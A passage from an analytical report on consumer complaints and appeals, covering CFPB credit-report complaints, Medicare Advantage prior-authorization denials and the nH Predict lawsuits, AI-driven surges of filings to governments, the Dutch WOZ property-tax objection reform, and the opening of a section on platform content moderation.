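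Rebecca Sheppard, the Colorado accountant whose credit report listed her ex-husband's student loan, had followed the recommended order and still ended up suing. ProPublica (2026) later reported that TransUnion had settled with her shortly after the press coverage, while Equifax and Experian were still contesting her lawsuit.

### Volumes since the changes

There is little evidence on whether the new hurdles have reduced complaints. WebRecon, a company that tracks consumer litigation, counted 30,983 CFPB complaints in January 2026, before the notices went up (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *January Consumer Litigation Filings* (2026)). It counted 26,988 in April, 19% fewer than in March but more than in April 2025 (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *April 2026 Consumer Litigation Filings* (2026)). The March count was therefore about 33,400, higher than January's even though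 the notices were up throughout March. The count rose modestly again in May.

WebRecon's numbers cover only a small share of the complaints sent to the portal, which received about 550,000 a month in 2025. They are close to that year's average of 32,000 debt-collection complaints a month, so they probably exclude complaints about credit reporting, the main target of the changes.

A count covering all products but only three states suggests that growth has slowed. News 12's *Complaints rise, relief falls as CFPB cuts hit tri-state consumers* (November 2026) found that complaints from New York, New Jersey and Connecticut had risen by 29% over the past year, whereas the national total had roughly doubled in each of the previous two years. The number of consumers who got relief fell by 17%, so relief per complaint fell by more than a third. If the hurdles had mainly removed bad complaints, that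 rate should have risen. It may have fallen for other reasons, such as the stricter definition of relief in the June manual, cuts at the CFPB, or a different mix of complaints. The three states accounted for 9% of complaints in 2025, and a national figure for 2026 isn't due until the CFPB's next annual report in spring 2027.

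## Health insurance denials that few patients appeal

Complaints about credit reports have multiplied, but older Americans rarely contest a health insurer's refusal to cover their care. In 2024, patients and their doctors appealed about one in nine refusals, and insurers reversed four out of five of those appealed. These figures come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research group KFF of data that insurers report to the government.

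Medicare is the US federal health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. In Medicare Advantage, which had 33 million members in 2024, private insurers provide the coverage. The government pays them a fixed amount per member, so an insurer keeps more money when it pays for less care. Nearly all members need *prior authorization*, the insurer's approval in advance, for some services, usually expensive ones such as chemotherapy.

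### From the request to the independent reviewer

Suppose an 80-year-old man breaks his hip, and his hospital doctor wants to send him to a skilled nursing facility for a few weeks of nursing and physiotherapy. The hospital sends the insurer a request with his records. Since January 2026, the insurer has had seven days to answer an ordinary request, down from 14. Its clinical staff compare the records with Medicare's coverage rules, and often with the insurer's own more detailed criteria. Each insurer must have a medical director responsible for the clinical accuracy of medical necessity decisions, according to *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG).

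Software can help check requests against the criteria or predict how much care a patient will need. The best-known example is nH Predict, from the insurer UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient with about six million earlier ones and estimates how many days of care that patient should need (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*).

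If the insurer refuses the nursing facility and offers home visits instead, the man or his doctor can appeal to the insurer for free. If the refusal was based on medical necessity, a physician who had no part in it must reconsider it. If the insurer upholds any part of its refusal, it must send the file to an independent reviewer under contract to the government, according to *Reconsideration by Part C Independent Review Entity (IRE)*, a page from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. The man doesn't have to ask for this. If enough money is at stake, he can then appeal to an administrative law judge and eventually a federal court. Patients whose insurer stops paying during a stay have a separate, faster way to appeal to an outside reviewer, but they usually have only a day or two to use it.

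The automatic second review of a health insurance denial helps only people who file the first appeal. On paper, the process is still much better than a credit dispute, where the credit bureau and the company that supplied the data review their own work.

### How many wrong refusals nobody contests

Insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and refused 4.1 million of them (7.7%) in whole or in part. A partial refusal might approve 10 of 14 therapy sessions. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, or about 470,000, leaving about 3.6 million unappealed. Insurers reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals, or about 380,000.

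The appeal figures alone can't show how many of the 3.6 million denials were wrong, which in principle could be none or all of them. Applying the 80.7% reversal rate would give 2.9 million, but that assumes the people who appealed were a random sample. People with strong cases have more reason to appeal, so 2.9 million is better read as an upper limit.

HHS OIG's 2022 report narrows the range because its reviewers looked at refusals whether or not anyone had appealed. They drew a random sample of 250 prior authorization refusals that 15 large insurers issued in the first week of June 2019, of which 247 were usable. Coding experts compared each with Medicare's rules, and physicians read the medical records when the decision depended on them. Reviewers counted care as medically necessary only if a panel of three physicians agreed.

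HHS OIG estimated that 13.3% of the refusals were for requests that met Medicare's rules (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%). Insurers reversed some of these within three months, equal to 2.8% of all refusals. They reversed every wrong refusal in the sample that anyone appealed, so apparently nobody had contested the rest, which made up 10.5% of all refusals.

| Assumption about the 3.6 million refusals that nobody appealed in 2024 | Wrong refusals among them |
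|---|---|
| None was wrong | 0 |
| Uncontested errors were as common as in the 2019 audit | about 430,000 |
| They were wrong as often as insurers reversed appealed refusals | about 2.9 million |
| All were wrong | about 3.6 million |

The most credible estimate is 430,000, but it's rough. Combining the extremes of the two confidence intervals gives a range of 130,000 to 730,000. The audit is also old. Patients appeal more often than in 2019, when they appealed 7.5% of denials, and since the 2024 plan year a rule has forbidden insurers to use stricter criteria than original Medicare, the government-run version. Stricter criteria were a common cause of the errors in the audit. For example, one insurer refused a CT scan because the patient hadn't had an X-ray first, which Medicare's rule for CT scans doesn't require. The inspector general couldn't tell at the time whether CMS would have allowed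 that criterion, so some of the 13.3% may have been permissible.

The insurers' trade group, AHIP, objected that the reviewers had faulted just 33 of 247 refusals and that insurers approved 95% of requests, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). The objection is fair for the average request, since insurers wrongly refused only about 1% of all requests in 2024 if 13.3% of refusals were still wrong. But about four in five people wrongly refused in 2019 got no correction within three months.

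### Who appeals

The audit also allows a rough estimate of how well patients and doctors choose which refusals to appeal. In 2019, they appealed 7.5% of refusals. If wrong refusals that insurers later reversed made up 2.8% of all refusals, about 37% of appealed refusals were wrong, roughly three times the rate of about 11% among the others. The calculation combines two data sets and relies on a small sample, so the true ratio could be quite different. Still, it suggests that the filing model from the first section is right that wrong refusals are more likely to be appealed, but greatly overestimates the difference.

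The model is far off for nursing-facility requests. In June 2024, 19 insurers denied 12% of these requests, and patients or their providers appealed 18% of the denials, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). They won 95% of those appeals. Appealing was free and a stay was worth thousands of dollars, so under the model almost everyone who wanted the stay should have appealed.

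Most patients presumably don't know the odds. Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, adds that appeals are taxing even on a good day and that people with cognitive decline may find them especially hard to file (Connole (2026), in *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency*). Their relatives may have to learn the process during a family emergency. A man leaving hospital this week has to go somewhere, and once he's at home a successful appeal may be of little use. Others may be content with the home visits, and some will accept that the insurer was right, much as some people who dropped credit disputes thought the matter unimportant.

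The burden of appealing may fall most heavily on the people least able to do it. Insurers and their contractors refused 40% of nursing-facility requests for people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else. Some of that gap may have a medical reason, since these residents already receive some care where they live. The inspector general asked CMS to investigate the cause.

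Appeal rates also differ between insurers. In 2024 patients appealed 19.9% of denials at CVS Health and 1.6% at Kaiser, which runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated group of doctors. Kaiser's doctors may make fewer requests that Kaiser would deny, or they may be less willing to contest its denials. KFF's data fit both explanations.

### What a high reversal rate proves

HHS OIG took the 95% reversal rate as a sign that insurers had initially denied some patients necessary care, and that denials nobody appealed were a concern. AHIP replied that the reports ignored that insurers often reverse a denial because the doctor's office has supplied information missing from the original request. Such a reversal corrects the outcome but doesn't show that the insurer misjudged the information it originally had.

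The 2019 figures partly support AHIP. Insurers reversed more than 80% of appealed refusals that year, or at least 6% of all refusals, while the audit found that only 2.8% of refusals were both wrong and reversed. More than half of the reversals may therefore have been due to something other than an error on the original record, such as new documents, a change in the patient's condition or a lenient reviewer. But the confidence interval for the 2.8% runs up to 5.7%, so it's also possible that nearly all of the reversals corrected errors.

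A denial for missing documents can also be the insurer's mistake. In one audited case, an insurer refused to cover a $3,674 Botox treatment for incontinence because it lacked records of the patient's earlier use of the drug, although the provider had already sent them. Yaver's proposal to require insurers to explain each reversal would help distinguish such mistakes from cases where documents were missing, if somebody checked the explanations.

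Comparing services shows why the reversal rate is a poor measure of decision quality. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* found that insurers reversed 43% of appealed refusals for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term care hospitals, which treat patients who need extended hospital care. Insurers refused far more of these requests to begin with, so reversal rates well below 95% don't show that their decisions were better. For long-term care hospitals, CVS refused 80%, Humana 72% and UnitedHealth 71%, while the other insurers together refused 42%, according to MedCity News (2026).

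A service with a much lower reversal rate on appeal can still have more wrong refusals per request. Suppose that unappealed refusals were wrong as often as appealed ones. An insurer that refuses 42 of 100 requests for a long-term care hospital, and would reverse 36% of those refusals on appeal, would make about 15 wrong refusals. An insurer that refuses 12 of 100 requests for a nursing facility, and would reverse 95% of those refusals, would make about 11.

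Reversal rates vary just as widely elsewhere. Original Medicare requires prior authorization for only a few services, many of them prone to overuse, and in 2022 it reversed 28.7% of appealed denials. Select Health's *2025 MEDICARE-H1994 CMS Prior Authorization Metrics* lists 2,461 refusals of non-urgent requests at one Medicare plan in 2025. Only 152 were appealed, and 147 of those appeals succeeded, so the 97% success rate covers about 6% of the refusals.

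Appeal and reversal rates also depend on what counts as an appeal. After a refusal, a hospital doctor has often been able to phone the insurer's doctor and persuade them to approve the care without a formal appeal. ACPA's *News to Note* (2026), a newsletter for doctors who advise hospitals on such matters, reports that insurers are replacing these calls with "informational discussions" that can't change the decision. Cases that used to end with a phone call would then become formal appeals, and both rates could rise without any change in how well insurers decide.

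Whatever the reason for the reversals, insurers can save money by denying care when few patients appeal, even if most appeals succeed. Of 1,000 nursing-facility requests, insurers refuse 120 and receive about 22 appeals. They reverse 21, so about 100 refusals stand. In 2018 original Medicare paid an average of $11,592 for a nursing-facility stay and $3,089 for home health care, so giving 100 patients home health care instead saves about $850,000. Some of that saving is legitimate, because some of the patients didn't need the facility. But an insurer that refuses freely and reverses its decision whenever a patient appeals saves money on those who don't appeal, even if nobody planned it.

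One proposal in Congress would penalise insurers whose denials are too often overturned on appeal. That would make careless denials more expensive, but an insurer could also avoid the penalty by upholding more of its denials on appeal. Counting only reversals by the independent reviewer would be safer, because that reviewer sees every denial the insurer upholds.

### The lawsuits over nH Predict

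Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other families sued in November 2023, alleging that the nH Predict tool had replaced physicians in such coverage decisions. UnitedHealth denies this, and a spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum described the tool as a guide to the help a patient may need (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

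The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" comes from the complaint. The plaintiffs allege that about 90% of challenged refusals were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures are right, then of 10,000 refusals, 18 were reversed, two were upheld and 9,980 were never appealed, so the overall error rate could be almost anything. The 0.2% figure is also hard to reconcile with the 18% of nursing-facility refusals that patients appealed in 2024, although the two figures may cover different decisions.

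HHS OIG found that naviHealth processed half of all nursing-facility requests in June 2024 and refused 14%, compared with 11% at insurers that processed requests themselves. Insurers reversed 97% of its refusals that were appealed. The Medicare Rights Center, an advocacy group, relays a news report that links this record to naviHealth's use of AI. These newer figures don't settle whether AI was responsible, because they cover decisions about whether to admit a patient, while nH Predict estimates how long one should stay, and the reversal rate across all the insurers was nearly as high.

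In February 2025, the federal judge dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. The other two concern UnitedHealth's promise, in its contract with members, that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. A jury may therefore have to decide who made each decision, and the tool's accuracy may never be central.

In March 2026 a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what the company hoped to gain from it and how it rewarded the staff who used it (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The company did not have to hand over the source code or the underlying data. The judge cited a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it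 began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But the tool can't explain all of UnitedHealth's refusals, as the judge accepted the company's evidence that it doesn't use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation or long-term care hospitals, where it refused 66% and 71% of requests in June 2024.

A trial is at least a year away. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask for class-action status and requires the case to be ready for trial by 6 December 2027. No fact witness had been deposed by August, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), which asked to add a new defence that the plaintiffs oppose. Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar suit in Kentucky. Cigna faces one in California over PxDx, a system that allegedly let its doctors deny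 claims in batches at about one a second.

### Rules that require a person to decide

CMS told insurers in February 2024 that software may assist with a coverage decision, but the decision must be based on the individual patient's circumstances. A prediction of how long a patient will need care can't by itself justify ending the patient's stay. Since January 2025, California has required that a licensed clinician, rather than an algorithm, decide whether care is medically necessary, but federal law exempts Medicare Advantage from most state insurance rules.

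Such rules are easy to satisfy on paper. If the allegation about PxDx is true, a doctor signed every refusal but can't have read the records. At naviHealth, managers set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the algorithm's projection, according to internal documents that the news outlet STAT obtained (InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*). For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the goal applied to each patient and not just to the average, clinicians had almost no room to disagree with the software. A regulator would learn more from how long clinicians spend on each refusal and how often they depart from the projection than from the signature.

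Better data may arrive soon. Insurers must now publish the share of requests that they approve after appeal. CMS is also collecting figures by plan and type of service in a trial that it expects to extend to all plans in 2027. Meanwhile, AI is spreading to original Medicare. In January 2026, CMS began testing AI for prior authorization in six states, on services that CMS considers vulnerable to fraud or abuse.

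### Appeals drafted with AI

Several services, including Fight Health Insurance and Claimable, now turn a refusal letter and some medical details into a draft appeal that cites research and the insurer's own policy. A general chatbot can do much the same. These tools reduce the effort of filing, which is probably part of why wrongly denied patients don't appeal.

Official figures show no surge in appeals up to 2024, when patients appealed 11.5% of refusals, compared with 11.7% the year before. But a national average could easily hide the effect of appeal tools that few people used at the time. Success rates from the companies that sell these tools can also mislead. A tool that wins 80% of its appeals does no better than the average Medicare Advantage appellant, and its customers may have had unusually strong cases.

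The 2019 audit allows a rough forecast of what would happen if AI tools doubled the number of appeals by adding 470,000 people at random from those who now don't appeal. About 12% of them, or 56,000, would have been wrongly refused. If insurers reversed only those refusals among the new appeals, the overall reversal rate would fall from 81% to about 46%, even though appeals were correcting more errors than before. Similarly, in the FTC's credit study, people who got help with their letters sent weaker disputes on average but won more corrections. If insurers instead kept reversing four in five appeals, they would also approve more than 300,000 requests that they had been entitled to refuse on the original record. The actual newcomers would probably have better cases than people chosen at random, since a patient still has to care enough to open the tool.

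Insurers reasonably worry about the volume of appeals, because they must forward every refusal they uphold to the independent reviewer, so a hopeless appeal gets two reviews. So far the burden looks small. Even if every unsuccessful appeal in 2024 had been frivolous, there would have been about 91,000 frivolous appeals, or one for every 580 requests. AHIP's reply to the 2026 reports concerned missing paperwork and unnecessary care, including an estimated $5.7 billion that Medicare had paid for unjustified inpatient rehabilitation. Facilities gain financially from such stays, so gaming is more likely to come from a provider who exaggerates a patient's needs than from the patient. An exaggerated appeal that succeeds would count as a reversal and make the insurer's original decision look worse.

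If AHIP is right that missing information causes many of the refusals, AI would do more good before the first decision than after it. Software could compare the request with the insurer's criteria and show the hospital which record was missing, which would spare the man with the broken hip both the refusal and the appeal.

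## AI-written filings to governments and the Dutch property-tax objections

Few Medicare patients appeal even though it is free, but many government offices receive more filings than they can handle. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases in which demand for a government service surged and officials or another credible source blamed AI. One is the Dutch system for contesting property valuations, where official figures show what happened after lawmakers cut the pay of the intermediaries who filed many of the appeals.

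### How the researchers found 84 surges

The researchers use "agentic flooding" for a rise in the number or complexity of requests that AI causes and that strains the service. They count ordinary chatbots as agents. They covered 12 countries and the same 13 areas of government in each, including benefits, courts, tax and freedom-of-information requests. A language model with web access suggested services that might be affected, 2,288 in all. Language models then gathered and reviewed evidence on nearly all of them, and the first author made the final decisions. Each case had to pass three tests:

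- AI could plausibly make filing cheaper, for example by writing a complaint that people can submit online.
- An official statement or another good source showed that demand had changed in a way that fits this mechanism.
- The government or a reputable outside source attributed the change to AI.

Fewer than one service in 25 passed, and the third test excluded the most services. The 84 cases come from 11 of the 12 countries. Officials linked 58 of them to AI, and only outside sources linked the other 26.

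In 87% of the cases, the mechanism was that AI made text easy to produce. A chatbot writes a legally competent letter, and a person does the rest by hand. Requests became more complex in 76 cases, more numerous in 50, and both in 42. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims, and some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. People there now contest refusals more often, though there is no evidence that their chances of winning have improved.

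Most filers acted in good faith. The exceptions include people in Brazil who applied for disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates, and campaigns in the US that challenged other people's voter registrations in bulk.

The researchers searched only for positive cases, so the study can't show how common such surges are. It also can't show how much of any surge AI caused, and the researchers don't claim that it does either. Only 25 of the 84 cases have yearly figures, and some of those series were already rising before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The first author followed the language models' recommendation on 98% of services, but the models recommended dropping 95% of them, so most of that agreement was about which services to leave out.

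The researchers argue that any other explanation would require officials in many countries to have made the same mistake independently, but the mistakes might not be independent. Officials read similar news, and those with a backlog have a reason to attribute it to an outside cause. A chatbot's style is also easier to notice than the effect of a rule change on the caseload. The CFPB, too, named AI agents as one cause of its surge in complaints without estimating their share.

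### How governments responded

Governments responded explicitly in 56% of the cases. Schmitz and colleagues divide the possible responses into suppressing demand and adding capacity.

| Strategy | Response | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress demand | Make filing harder | Japan blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation | 14 (17%) |
| Suppress demand | Make filing less rewarding | Smaller benefits, or fines for unsuccessful applications | No count given |
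| Add capacity | Redesign the service | South Korea introduced a service for checking that case numbers are real | 13 (15%) |
| Add capacity | Use AI to process filings | Brazil improved its detection of fake medical certificates | 21 (25%) |

Making filing harder is the quickest option. An office that already takes payments can raise a fee at short notice, and Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. But such hurdles deter poorer and less digitally skilled people most, and limiting the number of letters doesn't reduce their length. Schmitz and colleagues would rather governments prepare early, for instance by linking the most exposed services to a digital identity system. That would let an office enforce a limit per person and fill in data it already holds. Such projects can take years, so the researchers think it plausible that governments will fall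 back on hurdles when filings surge.

The researchers didn't measure whether any of the responses worked. The Dutch reform is a good case to examine because the regulator publishes the number of appeals each year. They class it as making filing harder, but property owners could still appeal on their own as easily as before. The reform cut what intermediaries could earn, which is closer to making filing less rewarding.

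### How a Dutch home gets its value

Dutch municipalities value about 9.5 million properties every year under the WOZ law. An error in a property's value can raise several bills, because the value determines the municipal property tax and, according to ESBL (2025), a research centre at Erasmus University Rotterdam, is also used by water boards and for income tax.

Assessors can't visit every home each year, so a statistical model estimates what each one would have sold for on 1 January of the previous year, using sales of similar homes and recorded features such as floor area, plot size and state of repair. The true market price lies somewhere in a range, because different buyers would have paid different amounts, but the tax has to be based on a single figure. Two valuations €10,000 apart can both be reasonable, so many appeals are arguable but not clearly right.

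The Waarderingskamer, the national regulator of these valuations, inspects them before owners receive them. For 2026 it selected 80 municipalities for closer study and had to repeat all or part of the inspection at about 15 of them, according to its *Staat van de WOZ 2026* (2026). Two had to postpone their valuations until 31 March.

An owner who disagrees with the municipality's valuation can appeal to the municipality free of charge within six weeks, which the Dutch call an objection. According to *No cure no pay in WOZ en BPM serieus probleem* (2021), the municipality has the initial burden of proving that its value is right. It reviews its own decision, as a credit bureau does, but the owner can then go to court. The owner can also see part of the reasoning, which according to *Indexeringscijfers vallen onder art. 40 lid 2 Wet WOZ* (2026) includes the index figures used to adjust older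 sale prices but not the evidence behind them. Many municipalities will also fix a simple mistake without a formal objection.

### How agents made money from objections

Many owners leave the objection to a firm that works on a no-cure-no-pay basis. COELO's *Kostenvergoeding volgens Bpb en de woz-beschikking* (2021), a study from the University of Groningen, found that homeowners often pay these firms nothing, whatever the outcome. The firms' income comes from the municipality, which must contribute to the cost of professional help when an objection fully or partly succeeds.

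The Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2023), the government's explanatory memorandum to the lower house of parliament, sets out the awards, which owners passed on to their agents. An agent earned one point for filing an objection and another for attending the hearing. At €296 a point, a successful objection brought in €592. A successful court case brought in €1,674, and one at the Supreme Court could bring in €3,348.

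These amounts were based on the work that an objection took in 1995. COELO estimated that agents now spent at most two hours on each one, including overheads, and that the hearing often took less than five minutes per property. Firms could produce objections in bulk without a chatbot, by adding arguments largely automatically or by filling standard texts with details such as the name of a noisy road.

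The award was also out of proportion to what the owner stood to gain. If the property tax is 0.1% of a home's value, an objection that lowers the value by €20,000 saves the owner €20 a year in that tax and earns the agent €592. Few people would spend an evening on paperwork for €20, but they lose nothing by letting an agent do it. The agent can afford to lose most of its cases. In 2023 agents won 21.3% of their home objections. If each win brought the full award, the average objection earned €126.

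Under these rules the agent's interests could differ from the owner's. The government pointed out that an agent could gain by holding back evidence until the case reached court, where the award was higher, or by litigating over procedure after the dispute about the value had ended. Agents also collected compensation for long delays that their own filings helped to cause. No-cure-no-pay cases cost the courts about €8 million a year from 2018 to 2022, roughly a quarter of all spending on tax cases. The Council of State, which advises on legislation, warned that these cases were pushing out others, some more important to society (Tweede Kamer).

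Even so, the government didn't want to ban the agents. In a 2022 answer to members of parliament, it argued that citizens should be able to hire an agent, including a no-cure-no-pay firm, because legal protection has to be easy to get (Tweede Kamer).

### Who objects and who wins

The table gives the Waarderingskamer's figures for homes, except that the cost awards also cover business property. The row for other filers is the total minus the agents' objections.

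| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rise in home values | 17.0% | 2.8% | 5.4% | 10.6% |
| Homes under objection | 685,000 | 355,000 | 286,000 | 220,000 |
| Filed by no-cure-no-pay agents | 305,000 | 188,000 | 154,000 | 36,000 |
| Filed by others, mostly owners | 380,000 | 167,000 | 132,000 | 184,000 |
| Reversal rate | 33.7% | 33.8% | 30.2% | due May 2027 |
| Cost awards paid | €41.0 million | €32.0 million | €14.5 million | not yet known |

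AI is unlikely to have caused most of the surge. Years before ChatGPT, between 2015 and 2019, objections grew from 160,000 to 204,000 and the agents' share rose from 17% to 43%, according to figures that members of parliament put to the government (Tweede Kamer, 2022). The 2023 peak came a few months after ChatGPT's release, but home values had just jumped by 17%, and owners' own objections more than doubled along with the agents'. Since then, chatbots have become far more capable, while the number of objections has fallen by two-thirds. The regulator's 2026 report discusses AI only as a tool for municipalities and for its own inspections. AI may have made some objections longer, but the Dutch case is better evidence about templates and cost awards than about chatbots.

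Agents win less often than other filers. The Waarderingskamer's *Landelijk onderzoek afhandeling (no-cure-no-pay-)bezwaren WOZ 2024* (2024) used data from 250 municipalities with 80% of all properties. Between 2022 and 2023, as the number of objections grew, the reversal rate for homes fell from 27.4% to 21.3% for agents and from 45.6% to 41.8% for everyone else. Members of parliament quoted figures in 2022 that gave professionals a slight lead, 52% to 49%, but the Waarderingskamer's figures come from a much fuller count.

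Still, agents in those municipalities obtained 52,589 corrections in 2023, or 29% of all the successful home objections. Where municipalities recorded a reason, more than half of the agents' successes involved secondary features of the home, such as its state of repair. Owners know about defects, such as a leaking roof, that the model doesn't account for. But a success doesn't always prove an error, because municipalities sometimes make a small adjustment to avoid a longer procedure. An agent with thousands of cases is well placed to exploit this.

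Pieter Omtzigt, a member of parliament, asked whether the high success rate meant that municipalities often set values too high. Government figures at the time showed that about four in ten home objections succeeded at least in part (Tweede Kamer). As with the Medicare denials, that rate is weak evidence about the people who never appealed. The regulator makes the opposite mistake when it says that home values are confirmed to be stable because objections changed fewer than 1% of them in 2025. More than 96% of homes had no objection that year, and some of their values were presumably wrong too.

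### Cutting the cost awards

The reform, which Staatsblad's *Wet herwaardering proceskostenvergoedingen WOZ en bpm* (2023) contains as enacted, took effect on 1 January 2024. It also covers the tax on imported cars, where one firm with four employees had filed more than 2,800 objections in 2022. The reform made three changes:

- It multiplied the cost award by 0.25.
- It fixed the compensation for delays by law.
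- It required the authorities to pay any award into a bank account in the owner's name.

The payment rule had no transition period, according to Van Rij (2024), the state secretary responsible. Agents who had been paid directly by the municipality now had to collect the money from each client.

A court ruling soon doubled the reduced award. In July 2024 the Supreme Court set aside the lower rate of €310 per point for tax objections because it might discriminate against taxpayers compared with people in other administrative disputes, whose rate was €624 (Polak (2024), in *HR*, an email to tax officials at the water boards). Lawmakers responded with an amendment that halved the multiplier for objections to 0.125 (Eerste Kamer (2024), a Dutch senate document). The next table shows how this changed the award for a successful objection with a hearing, and what an agent would earn on average if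 21.3% of objections succeeded.

| Rules in force | Rate per point | Multiplier | Award | Average per objection filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | €296 | 1 | €592 | €126 |
| Early 2024 | €310 | 0.25 | €155 | €33 |
| After the July 2024 ruling | €624 | 0.25 | €312 | €66 |
| After the amendment | €624 | 0.125 | €156 | €33 |

Filing for everyone who signs up is no longer profitable at €33 for up to two hours of work, unless software does nearly all of it.

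Agents challenged the reform itself as discriminatory, because awards in other kinds of cases had stayed the same. An adviser to the Supreme Court, Advocate-General Wattel, defended the law as a response to "parasitic" business models that lived off the state, according to *Het was een fijn gesprek maar uw bezwaar helaas te laat* (2025), a commentary from Erasmus University. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the reform but narrowed it. As the Hoge Raad's *Jaarverslag 2025*, the court's annual report, explains, the lower award applies only to agents whose business model has all three of these features:

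- They work on a no-cure-no-pay basis.
- The client must hand over the cost award.
- They litigate in such a way that the awards far exceed their reasonable costs.

Any other agent gets the normal award. The agent has to prove that the exception applies, and an April 2025 ruling required proof beyond reasonable doubt, according to *Webinar WOZ-jurisprudentie* (Mols and Witkam, 2026), a presentation for the regulator. In September 2025 the Supreme Court accepted that an agent who charged €750 per imported car was not working on a no-cure-no-pay basis, though a symbolic fee would not have been enough. In January 2026 the Amsterdam appeal court reached the same conclusion about a property-tax agent who charged €99 to assess a case and €250 to file an objection with a valuation report, and left the client 25% of any award.

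These rulings reward agents who charge their clients. At the 2024 rate, an agent outside the reform can earn €1,248 from a successful objection, eight times as much as one inside it. Suppose an owner pays such an agent €349 and has a 40% chance of winning. If the owner's share of the award is a quarter, or €312, the objection pays off on average only if the tax saving exceeds about €560. The fee would deter almost everyone who files on a whim, but also an owner who is certain of an error worth €200.

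### Weak objections or lost help?

The first-year fall in objections is poor evidence that the reform worked, although the Erasmus commentary attributed it to the reform. Between 2023 and 2024, objections filed by agents fell by 38%, but those filed without an agent fell by 56%, even though the law didn't affect awards to people who had no agent. Home values had risen by only 2.8%, so owners had less reason to object. The Waarderingskamer's *Staat van de WOZ 2025* (2025) also attributes part of the next year's fall to slower price growth. There were some early signs that the reform affected agents. Gemeente.nu, a local government news site, reported that several had left the market and that agents were withdrawing more objections than before.

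The evidence from 2026 is much stronger. Property values rose by 10.6%, which should have brought more objections, but objections filed by agents fell by 77%, from 154,000 to 36,000. The agents had also largely stopped advertising. One plausible reason for the delay is that firms kept going in the hope that the Supreme Court would strike down the reform.

Objections not filed by no-cure-no-pay agents rose by 39% in 2026, from 132,000 to 184,000, although the total fell. Some of the extra filers may be former clients of these agents who now object for themselves, perhaps with a chatbot to write the letter. Higher valuations must have prompted others. Some may be clients of agents who now charge a fee and so no longer count as no-cure-no-pay.

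At 2023 success rates, the 118,000 objections that agents no longer filed would have produced about 25,000 corrections (21.3%), and the 52,000 additional objections from others would produce about 22,000 (41.8%). If those rates held, most of the objections that disappeared would have failed, and other filers made up for nearly all of the lost corrections, though not necessarily for the same homes.

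The 2026 reversal rate, due in May 2027, will test this. If the 2023 rates still hold for each group, the overall rate should rise from 30% to about 38%. Municipalities would then make about 85,000 corrections, nearly as many as in 2025, from 66,000 fewer objections. If the rate stays near 30%, they will make about 20,000 fewer corrections. That would suggest either that owners lost help they needed or that the new filers have weaker cases than the old ones. Figures for each group would help show which explanation is right.

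The Waarderingskamer believes that owners are still well protected because most municipalities are easy to reach, many correct mistakes informally, and it saw no sign in the media or on social media of people struggling to object. The first two points are fair, and an informal correction can be better for the owner than a formal win. But someone who doesn't know that the municipality has the wrong floor area for her flat won't complain about it online, though an agent's advert might have prompted her to check. The regulator also reports that some groups of residents are still more willing to object than others, so the people who relied on agents may not be the ones who now file for themselves.

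The savings are clearer. Cost awards fell from €41.0 million in 2023 to €14.5 million in 2025, and court appeals about homes fell from 23,600 to 10,400. Agents filed 76% of the appeals in 2023. The regulator wants municipalities to spend the time they save on better records and more contact with residents.

Starting with the valuations for 2027, new rules also require municipalities to check the recorded features of homes with their owners from time to time before setting the value. Since most of the agents' successes came from wrongly recorded features, this could correct many errors before anyone objects. But it depends on owners answering, and those who don't are probably also less likely to object to the valuation.

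## Appeals against content removal on online platforms

The Dutch reform cut the money that intermediaries could make from appeals. EU law on social media instead keeps complaints about a platform's decisions free, but requires platforms to temporarily stop handling complaints from people who abuse the right to complain.

Platforms rely on software because they have so much content to moderate. Google removed 20.7 million YouTube videos for breaking its rules in the second half of 2025, according to its *Transparency Center*. Typically, software compares each post with digital fingerprints of material the platform has already banned. A classifier, a program trained on past decisions, then estimates how likely the post is to break a rule. The platform removes posts with high scores, sends doubtful ones to human moderators and leaves the rest up.

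Even small error rates produce many mistakes. Suppose users upload 100 million posts a day and 1% of them break the rules. Software that catches 95% of the bad posts and wrongly flags 1% of the others would remove 950,000 posts correctly and 990,000 by mistake. The platform could require a higher score before removing anything. If the software then caught 70% of the bad posts and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others, wrongful removals would fall to 99,000, but bad posts left up would rise from 50,000 to 300,000.

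### The complaint to the platform

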